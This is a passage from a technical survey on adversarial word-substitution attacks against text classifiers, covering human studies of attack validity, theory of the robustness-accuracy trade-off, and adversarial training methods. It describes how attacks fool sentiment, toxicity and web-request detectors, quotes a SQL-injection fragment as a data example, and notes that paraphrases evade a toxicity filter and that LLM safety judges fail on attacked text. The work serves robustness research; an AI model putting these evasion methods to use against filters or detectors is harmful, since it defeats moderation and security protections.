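| Meaning preserved, TextFooler (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
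| Meaning preserved, TF-adj (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TF-adj | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

With the same strict rules on MR, a genetic algorithm that used over 4,000 queries per text still succeeded only 12.0% of the time, so a weak search doesn't explain the drop.

TF-adj probably understates the vulnerability. Hauser and colleagues point out that its thresholds reject many substitutions that people accept. Some of its successful attacks also cause clear classification errors. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the review as positive. Chiang and Lee found that TF-adj often makes swaps of this kind, which are ungrammatical changes of word form that LanguageTool misses.

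Hauser and colleagues judged substitutions one at a time. For each of four attacks, crowdworkers rated 100 substitutions shown with the surrounding words, from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved:

| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
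| BAE | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has the strictest sentence check but the worst ratings. Its language model generates replacement words that fit the sentence, and antonyms often fit. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, BAE changed a "powerful" piece of film-making to a "short" one.

From these ratings Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. They counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was. If $q$ is the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

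$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues think makes these estimates too high, because people are less forgiving of several changes together. But if good substitutions cluster in the same texts, the true share of valid attacks could be higher. The raters also weren't entirely reliable. In a trial run, many agreed that swapping "good" for "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a clarifying example.

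Above all, the estimate concerns meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about the label itself. They ran nine attacks on sentiment classifiers and had 378 people label a mix of original and altered reviews, none longer than 50 words, without seeing the two versions side by side. People gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The attacks differed a great deal, and the differences follow the source of the replacement words:

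| Source of replacements | Share of altered texts given the original label |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings | IGA 87.5%, Kuleshov 86.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, FGA 84.2% |
| WordNet | PWWS 74.8% |
| HowNet | PSO 63.5% |
| Language model | BERT-Attack 71.1%, BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4% |

People's accuracy in labelling text altered by the four attacks in the top row did not differ significantly from their accuracy on unaltered text. For BAE and CLARE, they did little better than a coin flip. The HowNet figure casts doubt on the 91.9% success rate that Yoo and colleagues got with HowNet replacements, since many of the reworded texts may have deserved a new label.

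Hauser and colleagues count about 4% of TextFooler's successes as valid, while people in the later study still gave 85.9% of its texts the original label. Both figures can be right because a substitution can change a text's meaning slightly without changing its label. "A warm and comical film" is not quite "a warm and funny film", but it is still praise. A classifier's accuracy is measured against the label, and by that standard TextFooler does fairly well. The figures may not carry over to other tasks, since one word can reverse the sentiment of a short review but seldom changes the topic of a news item. Longer texts are probably also more likely to keep their labels. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that on the much longer IMDB reviews, people's accuracy was only 2% lower on altered texts than on originals.

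### Newer studies and language models as judges

Newer attacks can also have poor validity. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic scores in a shared competition, but human judges found that 7% of its samples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these samples targeted a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic edits.

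*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a better result on the task of telling true accounts of events from made-up ones. When 244 participants compared statements with a summary of the event, the rewritten deceptive statements seemed as realistic as the originals. Rewriting is also less likely to change the correct label in this task, because rewording a made-up story doesn't make it true.

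Many papers still don't have people check whether the altered text deserves its original label. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on attacks against automated peer review, calls most of its edits "semantically faithful" based on an automatic similarity score, which was above 0.98 for its word-level attacks.

Language models are an obvious substitute for human judges, but the evidence on how well they judge is mixed. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) had a Gemini model judge whether altered texts were equivalent to the originals, and compared its judgments with those of two people on 150 examples. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two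 people. The model was therefore about as good a judge as a second person, on a question where people often disagree.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did barely better than chance on material produced by attacks, although such judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets. The judges were deciding whether a chatbot's output was harmful, not whether altered text still deserved its original label. But a judge used to check labels may have the same weakness, working on ordinary text and failing on the strange text that an attack produces.

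The form of the question also matters when a model is the judge. *Q-FAKER* (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini which of two altered texts better preserved the meaning, in 166 cases. The answers rank the attacks but don't show whether either text still deserves its original label.

### Must an attack look natural?

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They conclude that existing attacks are impractical wherever people read the text, because a phishing email in odd English would make its target suspicious.

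Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from what real attackers want, which is to get a message past a filter. Someone posting abuse needs the target to understand it but doesn't care whether it looks tampered with. Morris and colleagues make the same allowance for people who share pirated documents, since their readers know the file has been altered and don't mind.

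*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) adds that spammers and social-media users are unlikely to search for synonyms and more likely to use crude edits such as misspellings. These edits look suspicious, but a reader can usually work out the intended words, so the original label still applies.

Strict similarity checks can also reject altered texts that are still harmful. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), paraphrases of hateful messages evaded Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, 84.2% of the time. Their average sentence similarity to the originals was 0.454, far below TextFooler's threshold, but a paraphrase can be just as hateful as the original.

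Both sides of the disagreement over whether altered text must read naturally have a point, because they have different attackers in mind. Fraudsters have to seem genuine, unlike trolls. In either case the text must still deserve its original label, so naturalness is best treated as an extra condition that depends on the attacker. Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" in a review reads well but fails as an attack on a sentiment classifier, because it changes the sentiment.

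### When the text has to work

For some inputs, the correct label depends on what the text does. *WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a BERT-based detector to classify website requests as harmless or malicious. One malicious request in its data puts the fragment `' or 'a='a` in a password field. If the site pastes this into a database query, the query's condition is always true, and the attacker may get in without a password. Replacing "or" with a word of similar English meaning would most likely make the database return an error. The altered request would then be harmless, and a detector that labels it harmless would be correct.

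The detector's clean accuracy was 99.7% and 99.4% on two datasets. Five standard text attacks reduced it to between 63.2% and 83.9%, with average sentence similarities of 0.84 to 0.97. Those similarity scores would be respectable for a film review, but the encoder that produced them is built for ordinary sentences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't guarantee a valid request or a working attack. Nobody can tell how many of the detector's errors are real without running the altered requests against a test server.

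They also tried reversing the order of a request's named parameters, which normally leaves its effect, and therefore its label, unchanged. This lowered the accuracy of a DistilBERT detector from 99.2% to 95.5% on one dataset, while WADBERT, which ignores parameter order, stayed at 99.7%. The drop is much smaller than under the text attacks, but it is much better evidence of a real weakness.

### What invalid examples do to the results

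Invalid examples make classifiers look weaker than they are. In the earlier worked example, an attack succeeded on 750 of 940 texts, or 79.8%. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people disagreed with the original label about 17 percentage points more often on altered texts than on unaltered ones. If 17% of the 750 texts had really changed label, about 623 genuine errors would remain, and the success rate would be 66%. At the rate for BAE and CLARE, it would be about 53%. This correction is rough, because an attacker whose first rewording was invalid could have found a valid one by searching further. Tightening the rules and rerunning the attack, as Morris and colleagues did, gives a better estimate.

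These labelling errors also distort comparisons between defences. When "riveting" becomes "baffling", scoring against the original label penalises a classifier that correctly changes its prediction and rewards one that doesn't.

Adversarial training usually gives each altered text its original label, so the "baffling" and "sappy" review goes into the training set as positive and the model learns from the wrong label. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the MR training set, test accuracy fell slightly. Adding 825 examples from TF-adj raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. The sets differ in size as well as quality, so the accuracy difference is only weak evidence that wrong labels caused the drop.

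Training on altered texts does not always lower accuracy on clean ones. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words with loosely related ones, and clean accuracy went from 94.6% to 94.8% on AG News and from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp. A news item contains many clues to its topic and can lose several, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single adjective. A model that has learned to disregard that adjective will also misclassify unaltered reviews that use it.

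## Why robustness can cost clean accuracy, and when it need not

A defence may lower clean accuracy because no classifier for the task can be good on both clean and adversarial inputs, or because such a classifier exists but training did not find it. More data or a better training method can solve the second problem but not the first.

### Pairs of texts that conflict

The invented reviews "I would now watch it again" (positive) and "I would not watch it again" (negative) differ by one letter. If the attacker may replace one letter, each review therefore lies in the other's $B(x)$. Suppose that pairs like this make up 8% of all texts, that both members of a pair are equally common, and that the classifier labels all remaining texts correctly under every change the attacker may make.

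The classifier can give the same label to both reviews in a pair and all their altered versions. It then gets one of the two reviews right, with or without an attack, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 96%. If it instead gives each review its correct label, clean accuracy rises to 100%, but the attacker can now turn either review into one with the opposite label, so robust accuracy falls to 92%.

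If the attacker may only delete a letter, they cannot turn either review into the other, but they can turn both into "I would no watch it again". The classifier has to give that text a single label, so it fails on one of the two reviews under attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 96%. Clean accuracy can still be 100%, because the classifier can label both originals correctly.

| Attacker may | Labels for the two originals | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
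|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | Same | 96% | 96% |
| Replace a letter | Different | 100% | 92% |
| Delete a letter | Different | 100% | up to 96% |

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, extended this kind of reasoning to any finite dataset. They draw a graph with one node per example and link examples of different classes whose perturbation sets overlap. Let $p_v$ be how common example $v$ is, and $q_v$ the probability that a classifier, which may choose labels at random, is right on the worst version of $v$. With two classes, the best possible robust accuracy is then

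$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_v \le 1 \ \text{ and } \ q_u + q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every linked pair}$$

The two letter rules produce the same links, so they have the same cap of 96%. The graph therefore can't show whether reaching that cap lowers clean accuracy.

With more classes, a link can join three or more examples. Take three equally common news items on different topics. The best randomised classifier is right half the time if each pair shares an altered version but no version is common to all three, and a third of the time if one version is common to all three. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers fell well short of this optimum on benchmark datasets, and by much more than in earlier work with two classes. Conflicts between examples evidently explain only part of the errors that these classifiers make under attack.

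The letter-replacing attacker also breaks the rule that an adversarial query must keep its true label. "I would not watch it again" is a negative review whatever the original said, so the robust accuracy of 92% counts a correct answer as an error. Reducing clean accuracy to remove this supposed error would make the classifier worse, so it is better to tighten $B(x)$ to exclude such edits.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

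Accuracy on clean inputs and robustness can conflict across a whole task, without the conflict involving any particular pair of texts. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

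With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time. Averaging the weak features works better. Their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

Now let the attacker shift every feature by up to $2\eta$. With 10,000 weak features, that is only 0.06. It is far too little to reverse the reliable feature, but it moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look exactly as they would in an example of the other class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, then

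$$\text{robust} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof compares clean examples with attacked ones that look the same to the classifier. In a share $1-p$ of clean examples, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features are right. In a share $p$ of attacked examples, the reliable feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The reliable feature disagrees with the weak ones in both cases, but the correct answers are opposite. A classifier that errs on a fraction $e$ of these clean examples is therefore right on the same fraction of the attacked ones.

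The same argument applies when all the features agree. Let $e'$ be the error rate on clean examples of that type. Then

$$\text{clean error} = p\,e' + (1-p)\,e, \qquad \text{accuracy under this attack} = (1-p)\,e' + p\,e$$

If the clean error is at most $\delta$, accuracy under attack is highest when $e' = 0$ and $e = \delta/(1-p)$, which gives the bound. For $p = 0.95$, robust accuracy is at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99% ($\delta = 1\%$), 76% when it is 96%, and 95% when it is 95%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches 95% on both. More training data can't help, because the bound applies to every classifier.

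This attacker changes every feature slightly, whereas a text attacker replaces a few whole words. A rough calculation suggests that the problem remains. Suppose each word of a 200-word review independently points to the correct label 60% of the time. On average, 120 words point to the correct label, and a majority vote is right more than 99% of the time. If the attacker replaces 20 of those 120 words with words that point the other way, the vote is tied on average and accuracy drops to about half. Twenty words are 10% of the review, the limit Li and colleagues set for attacks on IMDB.

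### Splitting the robust error in two

When a text $x$ counts against robust accuracy, the classifier either mislabels $x$ itself, or labels it correctly and mislabels some other member of $B(x)$. These cases never overlap, and they cover every failure as long as $x$ belongs to $B(x)$. Adding up their shares gives

$$\underbrace{1 - \text{robust}}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{1 - \text{clean}}_{\text{clean error}} + \text{boundary error}$$

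*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced this split. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that the attacker can move across its decision boundary. For the conflicting reviews, separate labels give a clean error of 0 and a boundary error of 8%, while a shared label gives a clean error of 4% and a boundary error of 0. The paper also gives an extreme case, in which a line is divided into alternating positive and negative stripes as wide as the attacker's reach. The most accurate classifier then has no clean error but 100% robust error, while a classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% of each.

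The split also generalises the earlier break-even calculation. If a share $a$ of queries is adversarial and the attacker finds every weakness, the overall error is the clean error plus $a$ times the boundary error. For the conflicting reviews, the overall error is $8a$% with separate labels and 4% with a shared label, so separate labels give the lower error when fewer than half of all queries are adversarial.

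Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes doesn't change smoothly with the network's parameters. The method that Zhang and colleagues built on the split, TRADES, minimises a smooth substitute for each part. Write $p(x)$ for the classifier's probabilities on $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the target:

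$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(p(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathcal{L}(p(x), p(x'))\right]$$

The term with the label $y$ penalises mistakes on clean inputs. The other term penalises the difference between the classifier's output on the original and its output on the altered version where that difference is largest. In each round, TRADES searches for this version with the network held fixed, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the two terms. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares the classifier's output on the altered version with the label, so it has no separate term for clean accuracy. The second term in TRADES doesn't involve the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled data.

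The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance. When $1/\lambda$ is close to zero, TRADES is ordinary training. When it is very large, the safest solution is to give every input the same output. Zhang and colleagues varied it on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits):

| $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: under attack | MNIST: clean | MNIST: under attack |
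|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

Robustness barely reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 each further gain in robustness came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. By the formula for overall error, moving the setting from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile if at least 19% of queries are adversarial, and moving it from 1 to 5 only if about 47% are. These break-even points treat accuracy under one attack as if it were robust accuracy, but they show that a setting chosen for the best result under attack may suit very few real services.

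### Useful features that are easy to change

Real data may contain many signals like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1 and $g$ scaled to have mean zero, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

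$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot g(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' \in B(x)} y \cdot g(x')\right] > 0$$

A fragile feature helps predict the label on clean inputs but becomes unreliable when an attacker changes the text. Ordinary training uses fragile features because they reduce the error on clean inputs. A robust classifier has to do without them, so it loses whatever accuracy they provided.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered each image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. Yet a new network trained on it correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained real information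 about the classes.

One objection is that the alterations may have added a little of what people see in the new class. To address this, a stricter version of the experiment gave every image of a given class the same new label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

This account also helps explain why an attack on a substitute model often works on the real target, since separately trained models learn many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover every adversarial example, because Nakkiran constructed some from which a new model learns nothing useful.

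Ilyas and colleagues ran these experiments on images, but the word "online" fits the same pattern. Inserting it made BERT mistake business stories for technology news in Xu and colleagues' tests. A classifier that ignored the word would resist this attack, but would probably mislabel a few genuine technology stories that contain little other evidence of their topic.

Robustness need not reduce accuracy, even when the data contain fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the robust one.

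### When the classes are far enough apart

Suppose that examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and that the attacker can move an input by less than $r$. Suppose also that a classifier gives every input the class of the nearest possible example. An altered input is less than $r$ from its original and therefore more than $r$ from every example of another class, so it always gets the correct label, and clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the classes in image benchmarks are separated in this way.

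Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between images from different classes. In standard experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel, nearly seven times as much. After setting aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, they found that the classes in three other image datasets were also separated by more than twice the allowed change. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the bound applies only if the attacker can shift each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages.

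The argument proves that a good classifier exists but gives no practical way to find one. The nearest-example rule requires knowing every input that could occur, and a dataset contains only a sample of them. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, writing that even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current models may owe their accuracy to fragile features that robust training would remove.

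In Yang and colleagues' experiments, much of the difficulty came from poor generalisation. An adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%, so much of the network's robustness on the training images didn't extend to new ones. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose together, accuracy and robustness were not in direct conflict at that point.

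### When the training data are too few

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding correct examples can make a model worse even when a perfect model exists. In a small version of the argument, the true rule is $y = 1 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2$, and the training data contain no information about either coefficient. The training method chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. If a correct example with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$ is then added, the method sets both to 0.5. This reduces the error in the coefficient of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 but increases the error in the coefficient of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5. The average error on clean inputs goes up if the variance of $x_2$ in those inputs is more than three times that of $x_1$.

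Adversarial training adds altered examples in a similar way, and with enough data the harm should disappear. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. Both patterns can occur in a theoretical model by Min and colleagues, where the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, provided the attacker is too weak to change the true label.

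The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues studied is robust self-training. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses that classifier to label a large unlabelled collection, and then trains a robust classifier on everything. They proved that in linear regression without noise, this never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to it. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images:

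| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Estimating the loss of clean accuracy fairly means comparing methods that use the same data. Without the unlabelled images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and TRADES by 11.2. With them, the losses were 4.6 and 6.7 points, about 40% smaller. The remaining loss may come from still having too little data, from the training method, or from a real conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

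Image researchers were still reporting a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in 2026. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) call it persistent. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of it to methods that gain robustness by restricting the model's flexibility.

### Which assumptions hold for text

The split into clean and boundary error and the conflict graph both apply to text unchanged, because they require only a set $B(x)$ that contains $x$. Yang and colleagues' argument also has a simple version for text. If no altered text belongs to the perturbation sets of two texts with different labels, a classifier can label every altered text correctly by giving it the label of its original.

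Distance is harder to transfer from images to text. The pixel limit is symmetric and the same for every image, so if one image can be changed into another, the second can also be changed into the first. Rules for text often lack this symmetry. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both allow each word to be replaced by any of its $k$ nearest neighbours within a maximum distance in the embedding space. A rare word may have a common word among its $k$ nearest neighbours even though the common word does not have the rare word among its own. If "now" could become "not" but "not" could not become "now", a classifier could label the "not" review correctly under every allowed substitution and still label the unaltered "now" review correctly. Robust accuracy would be capped at 96%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

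Other work on text, such as *CluCERT* (2025), limits the number of changed words, regardless of how far each word moves in embedding space. Results based on distances between embeddings depend on which embedding is used. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) reports that the distance within which a classifier's label stays the same shrank by one to two orders of magnitude when words had high-dimensional embeddings.

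It is also less clear that the classes are separated. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) found that a linear classifier sorted sentence embeddings into three classes with over 97% accuracy, and about 93% on new sentences. But this accuracy only measures how well a boundary divides the classes, and a permitted edit may still move a sentence across it. Sentence encoders also place a text very close to a copy whose meaning an antonym has reversed. Outside images, separation can fail. Of the 13 datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), five contained nearly identical examples with different labels, and removing the conflicts meant discarding 3% to 32% of the examples.

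Although word substitutions produce enormous perturbation sets, checking a dataset for conflicts is easy. Two texts can share an altered version only if they have the same number of words and, at every position, their words have a permitted form in common. Two separate 200-word reviews will almost never meet this condition. A collection like IMDB should therefore contain hardly any conflicts, so a classifier that is accurate and robust on those reviews almost certainly exists. Future reviews may still create conflicts, since somebody may well write a review that matches an existing one except for "baffling" in place of "riveting". Short texts are more likely to conflict than long ones. Conflicts between variants also limit defences that map altered words to a common form. For these defences, Jones and colleagues weigh stability (giving all variants of a text the same encoding) against fidelity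 (keeping different texts apart).

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that altered inputs keep their labels, and they list synonym replacement as an example. This is nearly true by definition for imperceptible changes to images, but for text it depends on the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that short reviews usually keep their label under TextFooler but often lose it under BAE. Robust self-training should suit text well because unlabelled text is plentiful, but only if the replacements preserve the label.

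The assumption holds exactly in one case from recent work on tokenisation. A tokeniser normally splits a text into one standard sequence of tokens, but the same characters can form many other sequences, and an attacker who can choose the sequence may change a model's behaviour without altering the text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) derives a limit on how much damage such an attack can do, which depends partly on the tokenisation. The analysis suggests that a model trained only on the standard sequences is more vulnerable than one trained on randomly varied ones.

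Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained language models to respond in the same way however a prompt was split into tokens. They proved that changing only how the prompt is tokenized leaves the best achievable model unchanged, so robustness to these attacks need not reduce accuracy. The trained models became more robust in all three model families tested, but lost some accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Since robustness here does not require lower accuracy, the loss must come from the training.

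## Training on altered text and on altered embeddings

A defender can try to make a classifier withstand altered text by training it on altered examples. The alterations can be rewordings, which an attack has to search for, or small shifts in the embeddings, which are quick to compute from a gradient. In published tests, the effect on clean accuracy ranges from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of six or more.

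### Adding attacked texts to the training set

In the simplest version, known as augmentation, the defender runs an attack such as TextFooler against an ordinary classifier, using the training texts. The defender then adds the successful rewordings to the training set under their original labels and retrains the classifier. For example, the rewording "A warm and comical film with a riveting plot" would be added as a positive review.

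In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, augmentation doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, from 19.1% to 38.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 94.4%. The gains were smaller on IMDB, where accuracy rose from 10.3% to 19.0% under TextFooler and from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack.

One reason for these modest gains is that the added rewordings cover almost none of $B(x)$. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) put the average number of word combinations for an IMDB review at $6^{108}$, or about $10^{84}$. Jia and colleagues' median of $10^{31}$ is a different count, but no training set could hold either number of examples. Adding random combinations is a poor substitute for an attack because it seldom finds the ones the model is likely to misclassify. Under a genetic attack on IMDB, a model trained on random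 combinations was 46 points less accurate than one trained with ASCC, Dong and colleagues' method.

Augmentation also requires the defender to choose an attack in advance, which Li and colleagues consider a drawback. An attacker who draws replacement words from another source may find rewordings unlike any in the training set. That could be why augmentation hardly helped against BERT-Attack on IMDB, though it helped against all three attacks on AG News.

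MixADA also trains on blends of two examples and their labels, to cover more of the possible inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was no more accurate under TextFooler attack than plain augmentation, scoring 37.5% on AG News and 19.0% on IMDB.

### Attacking the model while it trains

Once a classifier has learned from a batch of rewordings, the attacker can search for new ones. Adversarial training therefore repeats the attack as the model changes, which is slow when every rewording takes hundreds of queries. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack, A2T. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ranking the words by gradient instead of by deletion cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T, which also compares sentences with a smaller network, took 5,988 seconds.

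A2T trains the model for one ordinary pass through the data, then three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, it attacks randomly chosen training texts until it has successful rewordings equal in number to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the originals and the rewordings, with equal weight on both losses. Yoo and Qi tried shares from 0 to 100% on IMDB, and 20% gave the most robust model.

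They also tried a variant that takes replacements from a masked language model, as BAE does. The table gives their results for BERT on four datasets. Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

| | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
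| Clean accuracy, A2T | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| Clean accuracy, language-model variant | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |
| A2T's success rate, ordinary training | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| A2T's success rate, A2T training | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| TextFooler's success rate, ordinary training | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% | 97.5% |
| TextFooler's success rate, A2T training | 66.0% | 90.6% | 57.9% | 92.2% |

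A2T raised clean accuracy slightly on the three review datasets and lowered it slightly on SNLI. RoBERTa showed the same pattern. The language-model variant lowered clean accuracy on every dataset, probably because of wrong labels. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, BAE's rewordings often no longer matched their original label. Yoo and Qi give a similar explanation.

Robustness improved a great deal against A2T's own attack and much less against TextFooler. Robustness to TextFooler barely changed on MR and fell slightly on Yelp. Some of the improvement also doesn't depend on training against attacks, since translating training reviews into German and back, a common way to get more varied text, lowered A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%.

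Testing a model on adversarial examples made against another model can overstate its robustness. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 rewordings that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary BERT on IMDB, and the A2T-trained model labelled 93.96% of them correctly. But when TextFooler searched for new rewordings against the A2T-trained model, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

### Shifting embeddings instead of words

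Searching for words is slow because words are discrete. Embeddings are not, so a defender can use the gradient to find a harmful change to them directly. Let $X$ be the list of embeddings for a text, $\delta$ a shift added to it, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. Training then solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\right]$$

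The inner maximum is the worst loss that shifting a text's word embeddings by a length of $\epsilon$ or less can cause. For the outer minimum, training adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst loss, averaged over the training texts. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the whole text, so a large shift to one word leaves less for the others.

No formula gives the worst shift for a deep network, so the training program approaches it in steps. At step $t$ it computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves a distance $\alpha$ in that direction:

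$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

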